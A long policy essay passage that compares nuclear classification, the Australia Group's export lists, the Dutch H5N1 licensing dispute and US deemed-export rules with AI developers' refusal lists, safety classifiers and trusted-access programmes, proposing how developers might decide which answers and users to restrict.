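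The law punishes an outsider only if the outsider intended harm or had reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson think Warren made the second condition easy to prove because, by their account, he treated the editors as having reason to expect harm once he had found the article harmful. They argue that a court could treat developers the same way, especially those who have publicly warned about the risk. Their example is Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to seeing such risks from its models.

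The comparison omits the specific warnings the editors received before the lawsuit. Energy Department officials had read Morland's article, and they told the editors on two consecutive days that it contained Restricted Data and that publication would help other nations. Warren ruled more than three weeks later. A developer that warns about models in general has no comparable notice about a particular answer its model will write in the future. If courts treated general warnings as proof of knowledge, they would also give developers a reason to stop issuing them. Zhang and Henderson's argument becomes much stronger once officials have told a developer about a particular kind of answer and the developer has changed nothing.

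The *Progressive* rulings are also a weak foundation. Warren decided only that the government was likely to win, based on affidavits and without a trial. The government withdrew before the appeals court ruled on his decision, and the Supreme Court has never tested the statute against a publisher. The Free Speech Center describes his opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it is not binding.

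The case does not squarely settle the question of compilation either. Warren found that at least one of the three concepts had never appeared in the public literature, so he did not have to decide whether the government could suppress an article made entirely of published facts. His reasoning suggests he would have allowed it, but a later judge could accept all his findings and still disagree.

Before the hearing, the media law columnist James Goodale pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the born-secret theory spared the government from having to show a leak. The theory makes no distinction between a magazine, a physics textbook and a chatbot.

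The government has used the theory sparingly. History News Network reported that in 2015 the Energy Department objected to parts of a physicist's memoir about building the hydrogen bomb, but did not try to force changes or block the book. Officials may be less restrained with AI companies, since they acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, though under export law instead of the Atomic Energy Act. Some legal writers want to take the nuclear model further, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) presents the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

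Zhang and Henderson draw more cautious conclusions. They want the government to publish thresholds that tell developers when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions. They also want a clear procedure for smaller companies, which lack the private contacts with officials that large laboratories have. They add that federal law may override state laws on the same risks because it already covers this field. They end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. If ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

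### How officials classify combined facts

The eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* describes two separate ideas that Energy Department reviewers use. (RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are related categories.) Under "association", a few unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. Under "compilation", a large number of often similar facts become classified because their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Morland's article fits association better, since, according to one affidavit, eleven lines of the manuscript contained the basic secret. A model can do either, by connecting two facts in a sentence or by producing a complete survey.

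The rules are stricter about who can classify large collections. A trained reviewer can do so only if a classification guide already covers that kind of collection. Otherwise the Director of Classification must decide, as with any fact that no guide covers, by applying the undue-risk test in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. Reviewers never mark individual paragraphs of a compiled document as secret or open, because the collection is secret as a whole. A developer that hopes to fix an answer by removing one offending sentence will meet the same difficulty.

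Publishing information, even through a leak, does not automatically declassify it, though the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires officials to consider declassification when a disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. Reviewers must check a new document that borrows from open sources if the borrowed information might be classified. In 2018 the department replaced "public domain" with "open literature" in its Code of Federal Regulations text, for accuracy. The newer phrase describes where people can read something, without implying that the government has released it.

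### When joining public facts adds danger

Suppose a hazardous process has six steps, and the open literature describes three versions of each step, only one of which works. Someone choosing among them faces 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A page that picks the working version of every step reduces 729 to one, even though every fact on it has already appeared in print. Morland's article could help a country avoid dead ends in this way, which is why the government cared that earlier publications mixed correct hints with incorrect ones.

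How much the page adds depends on whether the reader can test each step separately. If so, the reader can eliminate the wrong versions one at a time, with at most twelve failures, and the page saves some work but gives little insight. If only the finished product shows whether the process worked, a reader without the page may have to try hundreds of combinations, each slow and expensive. Assembling public facts is therefore most dangerous when mistakes are hard to locate.

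The line is hard to draw because uplift depends on the reader, whom a safety classifier usually can't identify. An assembled answer matters most to someone who has the equipment but lacks the judgment, and Judge Warren had such a country in mind.

Compilations are also hard to judge because they grow gradually. Each new fact looks as harmless as the one before it, and any rule that blocks the tenth fact will seem arbitrary to a student who has just received the ninth. Judging each reply separately avoids this problem but misses what the replies add up to, so for the most dangerous subjects a developer has to consider the whole conversation.

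Finally, reviewers are prone to the error the defence witness described. An expert who knows the answer may overestimate how hard it is to work out from public sources, or may recognise the correct hint at once and think it obvious. A developer can reduce this error by giving the public literature to capable people who do not know the answer and seeing how far they get.

### Three answers from the same public facts

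Three users ask a model about the six-step process. The first asks what a published paper says about step two, and the model quotes it. The second asks for an overview, and the model lists the steps in order and says which published version of each is correct. The third describes an attempt that keeps failing. One of the six steps is wrong, which leaves twelve possible single changes to try, and the model identifies the right one.

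A public-availability rule would let the model say whatever people can already find in public. Its effect depends on whether a developer applies it to each fact or to the whole answer.

| Answer | Every fact must be public | An equivalent account must be public | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted public fact | Allowed | Allowed | One published version of one step |
| Organised summary | Allowed | Blocked, unless a review of the same quality exists | One combination instead of 729 |
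| Advice on the user's own attempt | Allowed, if it draws on published facts | Almost always blocked | One change to try instead of twelve |

The rule allows all three answers if it is applied to each fact separately. That is a serious defect, because the last answer may be a single textbook sentence that is valuable only because the model chose it. A reviewer would find the summary much more alarming, but the short reply may be what makes a real attempt succeed. If the rule is applied to the whole answer, it allows only the quotation and perhaps the summary. An overview that listed all eighteen versions without choosing among them would be a milder case, because it would save the user some library research but still leave 729 possible combinations.

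The whole-answer version would be absurd as a general policy, because people mostly want a model to apply general knowledge to their particular problem, and nobody has published advice on a particular user's broken spreadsheet. It makes sense only in subjects the developer has already decided to restrict. Even there, most people who ask for help with a failing experiment are legitimate researchers, so a developer that blocks such advice for the public should offer it through trusted access.

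Part 1045 suggests a way to limit the use of the whole-answer test. A developer could let its safety classifier block an answer for the facts it combines only when a written rule names that kind of combination. If the classifier flags any other combination, the answer would go to the specialist who rules on blocked requests. The specialist would compare it with the best published account and record what the model had selected, arranged or completed. If there is nothing to record, the answer is no more dangerous than its sources, and the model should give it.

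## Keeping a shared list in the Australia Group

A developer that works from a list of dangerous subjects has to keep the list current, and the list's usefulness also depends on what competitors put on theirs. If one company's model refuses a question and another's answers it, the first company has mostly just lost a customer. Governments had this problem with chemical exports in the 1980s, so they set up the Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union now keep common lists of sensitive chemicals, organisms, equipment and know-how.

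### How the group makes decisions

United Nations investigators looking into reports of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that several Western countries had supplied Iraq with ingredients and equipment. In response, fifteen countries formed the Australia Group in 1985, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), a review by Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Governments tightened their controls a few years later, after it emerged that Western firms had also helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The group began covering biological weapons in 1991 and later added equipment and technology.

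The Australia Group is not based on a treaty, and a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that participation is voluntary. Members decide everything by consensus, so a single country can block a change. The full group meets once a year, usually in Paris, but a smaller meeting of licensing officials can normally change the lists without the full group's approval. Members can also adopt a change between meetings if nobody objects by a set date. A change has no legal effect in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

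The Australia Group's current rules, its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), also leave the decision to license a sale to "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government". Under these rules, officials should weigh the buyer's record, the stated use and whether anyone has refused the same buyer before. A government may add its own conditions or control items that are not on the lists, so the lists are a minimum standard.

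Consensus works partly because the members think alike. Russia is not in the Australia Group but belongs to the other three main export-control groups, and Brockmann rates the Australia Group the most consistent of the four at agreeing on list changes. But developing countries have long suspected the group of keeping useful technology from them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, that many states saw as a criticism of all such groups. The Australia Group publishes its lists partly to answer such complaints, and many non-members use them. If the largest AI companies agreed on a list in private, smaller ones would have similar grounds to object.

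### What a technology control covers

The Australia Group controls technology connected to the items on its lists. Its *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. Controlled technology for these fermenters can include blueprints, manuals and training. The group has similar controls on technology for the organisms and toxins on its other lists.

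Enemark (2017) reports in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that members agreed in 2002 to control intangible transfers as well, such as a telephone call in which an engineer explains the fermenter's design to a foreign buyer. A 2009 regulation gave EU member states a common legal basis for controlling these transfers.

A technology control is much narrower than the born-secret rule. It covers only information tied to a named organism or machine, so it does not cover a dangerous method that involves nothing on the lists.

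The group also exempts three kinds of information from technology controls. The first is the minimum an inventor needs to apply for a patent. The second is anything in the public domain, meaning it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This test depends on how information circulates, so a report on an open library shelf could pass it even if officials had put it there by mistake. Judge Warren's reading in the *Progressive* case did not allow this. The third is basic scientific research, defined as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

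A licence to export a listed machine also covers the minimum technology the buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it, but not the information needed to build another. Developers could run trusted access the same way. Approval for a project would cover the answers that project needs, and a question about a different organism would need separate approval.

The 2022 list did not include general-purpose AI models. The closest entry was software for certain DNA-making machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A chatbot's answer could still count as controlled technology if it were specific enough, concerned a listed item and went beyond what was already public.

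### Unlisted items and rival sellers

Under the guidelines, catch-all controls apply to unlisted items in two cases. If a government tells an exporter that an item may be meant for chemical or biological weapons, it must require a licence. If an exporter knows of such a purpose, the exporter must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. These controls depend on what the government or exporter knows about the buyer, so they need no technical description of the item.

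The rule against undercutting deals with competition between sellers. Suppose one member refuses to let a firm sell a listed fermenter to a particular laboratory, and the laboratory then orders a similar machine from a firm in a second member country. The second government must consult the first before approving the sale, unless the refusal has expired or the first government has withdrawn it. The rule covers the same chemical or organism, or equipment of similar performance, going to the same recipient. After the consultation, the second government can still approve the sale, but it will know about the earlier refusal.

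The no-undercut policy does not cover refusals under a catch-all control. The guidelines only encourage members to share information about those. This gap tends to affect new technology, because many governments, Brockmann reports, prefer to handle emerging technologies through catch-all controls and outreach until the technical details are settled enough to define a list entry. Until then, a laboratory refused by one member can apply to another, whose government may never hear about the first refusal.

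### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of people. The team submitted a paper to *Science*, an American journal. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing some of the methods before publication. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything, and in March the board reversed its recommendation, voting twelve to six on Fouchier's paper.

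The Dutch government could intervene separately through export controls. EU law listed the virus, so detailed information about it was controlled technology. In March 2012 ministers told parliament, in a letter filed under the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that anyone transferring such information needed an export licence. They had already issued a licence, on strict conditions, so that a small circle of health experts could discuss the work at the February meeting. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that the US board's foreign experts also needed licences, and that they could read the new drafts only on paper and had to hand them back.

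Officials used export law largely because they had little else. Slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe the licence as "the only instrument available". In September 2012 ministers acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the country had no policy covering dual-use research from funding application to publication. Fouchier's team had met the laboratory rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and the dispute began only when the results were ready to publish.

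Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for exporting without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000, according to Enemark. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April and received his licence three days later. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker, the state secretary who granted it, cited the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. *Science* published the paper in June.

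Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. It argued that the work was basic research, because its overall aim was to understand how the virus spreads, and that the methods were already in the public domain. The ministry replied that even if the overall aim was general, the individual experiments had practical objectives. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, sets out the grounds on which the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry in September 2013:

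- Both sides accepted that the virus was on the EU list and that technology for it was controlled.
- The regulation exists mainly to prevent the spread of weapons, so the court read its exemptions narrowly.
- Making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research.
- The methods were known, but the team's choices among them had produced new results, so the paper was not in the public domain.

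The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, Enemark reports. Erasmus also raised the undercutting problem, warning that no other EU country would demand a licence in a similar case, even though all of them apply the same regulation. That would leave Dutch scientists under stricter rules than their colleagues. The judges dismissed this as hypothetical.

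In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Erasmus had received its licence without conditions, so winning could not improve its position, and the court would not rule just to settle future cases. It held that the ministry should never have considered Erasmus's original objection and that the district court should not have heard the case. The government told the Dutch lower house that the export-control system remained in place. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who followed the case, gave the common view that scientists must still ask for a licence and that anyone who disagrees should sue before applying for one.

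The case exposed a weakness in the basic-research exemption, which depends on the aim of the work. Almost any academic project has a practical aim if an official examines it closely and a general one if its author describes it broadly. Fouchier himself presented the study both as basic research and as useful for vaccines. Charatsis traces the exemption's definition of basic research, which does not take danger into account, to an OECD manual for measuring research spending. The manual even has an intermediate category, basic research oriented towards future uses.

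AI developers face the same weakness when they allow answers for "research" or "education". A safety classifier can infer the user's purpose only from what the user types, and Google's written exceptions for scientific and educational content have to rely on similar evidence. The Haarlem court was right on this point that researchers cannot certify their own work, although its ruling no longer stands. A developer can define the exemption by what the answer contains, or have someone other than the user confirm the purpose.

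In deciding whether the public-domain exemption applied, the court judged the paper as a whole instead of method by method, which is the stricter of the two ways to apply a public-availability rule. European virologists cited by Charatsis estimate that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed organisms. Reviewing all of them this way would burden both the scientists and the licensing office.

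Export licensing is also poorly suited to publication because a licence is meant to approve a particular recipient, and a journal article is open to everyone. As an option between censorship and full publication, Enemark proposes a permit to send the complete findings to named scientists. He expects this to help the authors' careers less than a journal article would. The licence for the February meeting shows that such sharing was already possible on a small scale. AI developers could do this more easily, since a model answers one account at a time and trusted access already relies on a list of approved users.

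### The group's pace and the pace of AI

AI has come up at each of the group's last three annual plenaries. The Australia Group (2024) listed it among the technologies members discussed at the June 2024 plenary, along with DNA synthesis and automation. A year later, according to the Australia Group (2025), members discussed AI "and noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) used the same words in its statement of 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5.

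The repeated sentence is weak evidence of what the experts discussed because, as Brockmann notes, the chair's statements consist largely of standard wording and the substantive work is confidential. But an AI developer looking for guidance has only the published sentence.

Outside observers often complain that the group is slow to control emerging technologies. Brockmann reports the usual explanation that the group meets at most twice a year, needs consensus and lacks high-level political support, but adds that the delay can be deliberate. Governments may not yet agree on the risk, and they do not want to hold back useful science or lose business. In a joint statement from its anniversary meeting in Sydney, the group called itself "agile and responsive" (Australia Group, 2025).

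National rules add to the delay. Members agreed on a set of changes in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020, and the US Commerce Department put them into effect on 17 June, more than four months later. At that speed, a change agreed at the June 2026 plenary would have reached American exporters in late October. Anthropic released Fable 5 during that plenary and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than three weeks after the change would have reached exporters. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Australia Group's next plenary is due in mid-2027, with one smaller meeting before it.

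The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Australia Group lists organisms and machines, which change much more slowly than AI models. A list of dangerous organisms that was right in June is probably still right in November, but how much a model can add to what a user could find elsewhere changes with each release. Developers could therefore review a common list of subjects once or twice a year and test every new model against it before release.

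### What AI developers share

The closest thing AI companies have to the Australia Group is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum also publishes joint reports on how safeguards work, such as *Frontier Mitigations*. The agreement and reports together resemble the Australia Group's closed sessions, where officials compare illicit buying methods and enforcement cases. The agreement does not commit members to refuse the same requests or to tell each other when they turn a customer away.

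A no-undercut rule would suit trusted access best, because the developer knows who is applying. If OpenAI rejected a laboratory's application over a suspected weapons link, and the laboratory then asked Anthropic for help with the same project, Anthropic would consult OpenAI before deciding for itself. Notices of refusal should expire, as they do in the Australia Group, so that an old refusal does not count against a laboratory indefinitely. Companies would need legal advice first, because competitors who agree to turn away the same customer can face antitrust claims, and sharing an applicant's details raises privacy questions. Governments do not face these problems in the same way.

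The rule doesn't stop an anonymous user who is refused by one chatbot from trying another. Only a common minimum list could help with that, and any capable open-weight model would weaken it. A common list also spreads mistakes. Now, a student wrongly refused by one model can often get the answer from a competitor, which gives the company that refused a commercial reason to fix the mistake. If every company makes the same mistake, the student can't get the answer from any of them, and no company loses business by keeping it. The shared list should therefore be short and cover only subjects the companies would refuse anyway, and each company should be free to refuse more.

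Developers also need a catch-all rule for what the list leaves out. The Australia Group's two triggers, a warning from outside or the company's own knowledge of a weapons purpose, would work well for this. Anthropic acted on something like the second when it investigated the user linked to a military research institute. Both triggers require evidence about the user. Without that requirement, the rule would cover any question that sounds alarming, and developers would again refuse too much.

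Unlike the Australia Group, developers should include catch-all refusals in any notices they exchange. A model can suggest a method that no list mentions, and the first company to notice someone pursuing it may be the only one that knows to look for it.

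## Deciding who may receive an answer under the deemed-export rule

A developer with a good list of sensitive subjects still has to decide which users may have the answers. Enemark's proposed permit for bird flu research would have required an official to choose scientists by name. US export law starts with nationality. An engineer who shows a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague has, under the law, exported it to that colleague's country, even if the drawing never leaves the building.

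### What counts as technology and as release

The deemed-export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's Commerce Control List incorporates the entries of the Australia Group and three other international groups. The drawings a factory would need to build a fermenter contain a great deal of controlled technology, while a sales brochure for one contains none.

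Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when someone shares it in speech or writing. A factory tour or a phone call can therefore be an export. The rule also covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. Giving someone a password requires the same permission as giving them the file, if the giver knows that the password will open it. A developer could apply the same principle to accounts and treat a login shared around a laboratory as access for everyone who uses it.

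### How the rules assign a nationality

BIS treats a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to green card holders, naturalized US citizens, or protected persons such as refugees and people granted asylum. It applies to all other foreigners, including tourists, students and diplomats. Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the country.

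Weapons fall under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. The ITAR controls "technical data" on defence articles, including biological agents designed or modified for military use. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the main difference over nationality is that the ITAR treats a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residency. The lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) add in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the State Department requires authorisation for almost any release to a foreigner, and that its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

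Suppose a file open on a screen in a Boston office contains either unpublished production drawings for a listed fermenter or technical data on an agent modified for military use.

| Person at the screen | Fermenter drawings (Commerce rules) | Military agent data (State Department rules) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No export | No export |
| South African with a green card | No export | No export |
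| Canadian | Export to Canada, no licence needed because Canada is in the Australia Group | Export to Canada, authorisation needed |
| Canadian who was once a South African citizen | Export to Canada, no licence needed | Export to Canada and South Africa, authorisation needed |
| South African on a work visa | Export to South Africa, licence needed | Export to South Africa, authorisation needed |

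The drawings are equally useful to all five people. The two South Africans could be sisters who trained in the same laboratory, yet only one of them needs a licence. The rule uses nationality as a rough guide to where information will go next and which government might pressure the person who has it. That is reasonable when the concern is a foreign state's weapons programme, but it is almost no help in judging whether an individual means harm.

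### What falls outside the rule

If the fermenter's maker had posted the drawings online for anyone to read, nobody in the Boston office would need a licence to see them. The published-information exclusion covers material in open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, public conferences and public websites. It also covers a manuscript sent to a journal, even one with foreign editors, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance, so an American laboratory in Fouchier's position would ordinarily not have needed a Commerce licence to submit its paper.

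BIS makes an exception for some ready-to-use files. It still controls computer code for making certain firearms after someone posts it online if a machine tool or 3D printer can run the code directly. Turning a written explanation into a gun part takes much more skill than running a finished file. Developers could draw a similar line in cybersecurity by letting a model explain a published software flaw but not provide a working program that exploits it.

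A separate exclusion covers anything an academic institution releases in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory. Whether it applies is easier to verify than a user's claim to be asking for educational purposes, because the university publishes the catalogue and the student can't change it.

The fundamental-research exclusion covers technology that arises in research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, whereas the Dutch court in the bird flu case asked whether the work had a practical aim. A licensing officer can settle the American question by reading the research contract. If a sponsor may veto publication, the exclusion no longer applies, and the laboratory's foreign students may then need licences for work that previously required none. The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research,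 so controlled drawings that a company lends to a university for an open project stay controlled.

The idea grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was gathering military technology from US laboratories and conferences. In August 1982, the Defense Department's objections led to the withdrawal of about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel found that much technology was leaking to the Soviet Union but very little of it came from open university research.

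The Corson panel wanted most university research to be free of restrictions and a small part to be classified. In between it left a grey area, where the government might impose limited controls if a technology met all of four conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
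- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security required it, and left the rest unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Officials could therefore classify a result, but they were not supposed to leave it unclassified and restrict who could hear about it. BIS added the current definitions of "published" and "fundamental research" to its regulations in a June 2016 rule (BIS (2016)).

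The Corson conditions would make a good test for refusals. The last is the most useful because, like the uplift standard, it requires the developer to look at what other sources offer before restricting anything. The panel's overall approach is harder for developers to copy. Much of the information they handle is neither secret nor published, and they keep their test results confidential, so the research exclusion seldom protects them.

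### Licences, delays and the Roth case

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, BIS has nine days for its first review, and any other agencies it consults then have 30 days to make a recommendation. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of receiving it, although this period can pause while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions.

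BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal year 2023, it processed 37,943 in an average of 38 days (*Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*). BIS notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025, but the average for 2024 was already 60 days. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff and reports that some routine applications had waited indefinitely. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also found that processing had slowed and blamed staff turnover and the shutdown, among other factors.

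BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. The low denial rate is weak evidence that the rule imposes little burden. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, points out that firms seldom pay for an application they expect to fail.

These totals combine deemed exports with shipments of goods. BIS publishes separate statistics on deemed exports, but the latest set on its licensing page covers 2018 to 2022. Deemed exports can make up a large share of the licences for one country. In fiscal 2002, they accounted for about 310 (40%) of the 777 licences BIS approved for China.

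Breaking the rules can lead to prison, as it did for John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. He worked with a small company on a US Air Force contract to control drones in flight with plasma. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data, and in 2006 he took project documents on a lecture trip to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

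In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and violating the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. In July 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* in January 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the State Department's list of weapons.

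Roth did the work on a campus with graduate students, but the Air Force contract restricted it, so he couldn't rely on the research exclusion. The prosecution also didn't need to show that either student had passed anything on. Most university cases have much milder outcomes. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* reported in August 2024 that BIS had received nine disclosures from universities that might have broken the deemed-export rule.

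### How the rule can hinder safety tests of AI models

Before releasing a model, AI companies ask specialists to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists write difficult questions, hold long conversations with the model and record what it gets right. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue that the questions, the answers and the final report may all contain controlled information. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and a company that shares a test result with a British specialist in California may be exporting it to Britain.

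Permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish these tests in weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers and get a worse test, or risk breaking the law. American testers face legal uncertainty too, because BIS forbids US persons to support work that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher who coaxes a model into describing such a weapon might worry about breaking that rule. The authors think good-faith testing should not count as a violation, but they want BIS to confirm it.

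OpenAI made a similar complaint in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

The rule is a real obstacle, but in fewer cases than it first appears. The article names Canada, Britain and the EU countries as home to many leading experts, and all of these belong to the Australia Group. The article itself says that BIS requires no licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of member countries, which covers many scenarios. BIS can also issue one authorisation for several years of repeated transfers to the same people. The problem is therefore greatest for experts from other countries and for test results that involve military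 agents, where the State Department's rules apply to allies too. The article does not describe any particular test that a company delayed or abandoned.

Companies have the same problem with foreign employees who use unreleased models, which may lack the public version's safeguards. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, an AI company would log its staff's conversations with internal models, screen users and carry out regular audits.

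Bloomfield and colleagues also think the rule gives developers a reason to learn what their models can do before releasing them, because a developer might be liable for an export if its public model gave controlled biological information to foreign users. They would keep that liability and exempt approved testing organisations, under conditions such as restriction to low-risk nationalities, staff screening, stored records and periodic audits. This is better than exempting AI companies from the rule altogether, which would remove the legal risk that encourages them to test.

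The government has already waived the nationality test once for technology it considered vital. When it began requiring licences to send advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it exempted releases to Chinese nationals inside the United States. Officials decided that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk of leaks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). The inspectors did not dispute that choice, but they objected that BIS was relying on companies to control access internally and had no programme to assess whether those controls worked.

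### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers face the same choice when they loosen safeguards for some users. In their trusted-access programmes, they mostly consider who the applicant is and what the work is for.

| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Research organisations | Identity, affiliation, and whether the project fits the institution's mission | Use of the models for the project in the application |
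| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individual defenders and companies | The individual's identity, or the company's request for its team | Fewer refusals on defensive work, with malware and unauthorised attacks still forbidden |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Cyberdefenders and life scientists | Anthropic vets the customer and by default keeps its data for 30 days | The model behind Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks on risky work |

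The cybersecurity programmes are newer. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and individuals could qualify by proving who they were. In April Anthropic was more selective and gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, to roughly fifty organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI's broader programme is open to an independent researcher who finds flaws in free software at weekends. Anthropic's selection was easier to supervise, but it depended on the company knowing in advance whose software mattered.

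Biology programmes require more than proof of identity because a passport doesn't show that someone has a safe laboratory. Cybersecurity work needs only a computer, and many skilled defenders have no institutional affiliation. A developer that used the same application form for both fields would turn away many good security researchers or admit too many unsupervised biologists.

### Four ways to sort users

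Nationality is the easiest of these criteria to write into a rule, but it predicts misuse poorly. Anyone can hide their location from a chatbot, and Just Security's article notes that users can also lie about who they are. A developer that checked passports would catch some of this, but it would also turn away foreign scientists whose help it needs. A nationality rule would also have admitted Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at an Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, though he died before any trial.

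Sorting by institution works better in biology, because a good laboratory has safety staff, permits and colleagues who notice odd behaviour. Ivins would have passed this test too, since he worked at a leading defence laboratory. The test also excludes small companies, independent researchers and most students. Institutions can have more than one purpose, as Anthropic found when it investigated scientists linked to a military research institute. A developer that approves a university relies on the university to control who uses the account, an arrangement the inspector general criticised at BIS. The developer could ask for a list of users and audit a few accounts each year.

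Anyone can type a stated purpose, so it is almost worthless until someone compares it with other evidence. BIS officers check whether the use described in an application fits how industry generally uses the item, and whether the buyer may receive it. BIS also checks how buyers are using American goods. It completed 1,840 of these checks in fiscal 2025, and 1,786 of them (97%) took place after shipment. A developer can do this more easily, because it can compare each question with the project in the application. If a laboratory approved for vaccine research starts asking about an unrelated toxin, the developer can pause the account and ask why.

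A developer can also give everyone the same answer. This protects privacy, takes no work to administer and is right for most subjects, including the student's question about live vaccines. It fails when answers become risky, because a strict rule blocks even the virologist who holds every permit, while a loose one lets a stranger who has supplied only an email address get the answer.

Developers should require more checks as the danger of a request rises. Anyone should get textbook biology. For defensive security work, proof of identity is probably enough. Extended help with dangerous pathogens should require an institution to vouch for the user and a project that the developer can check the questions against. Nationality should matter only where the law requires it, such as when a company shares controlled technology with a tester.

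Developers could model trusted access on BIS's multiyear authorisations, which cover specified information, named recipients and a fixed period. Each grant would name the person, the institution and the project, and would lapse if any of them changed. A virologist who moved to another university would have to apply again, and the old university could not pass the account to someone else.

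## Who is responsible for what a model discloses

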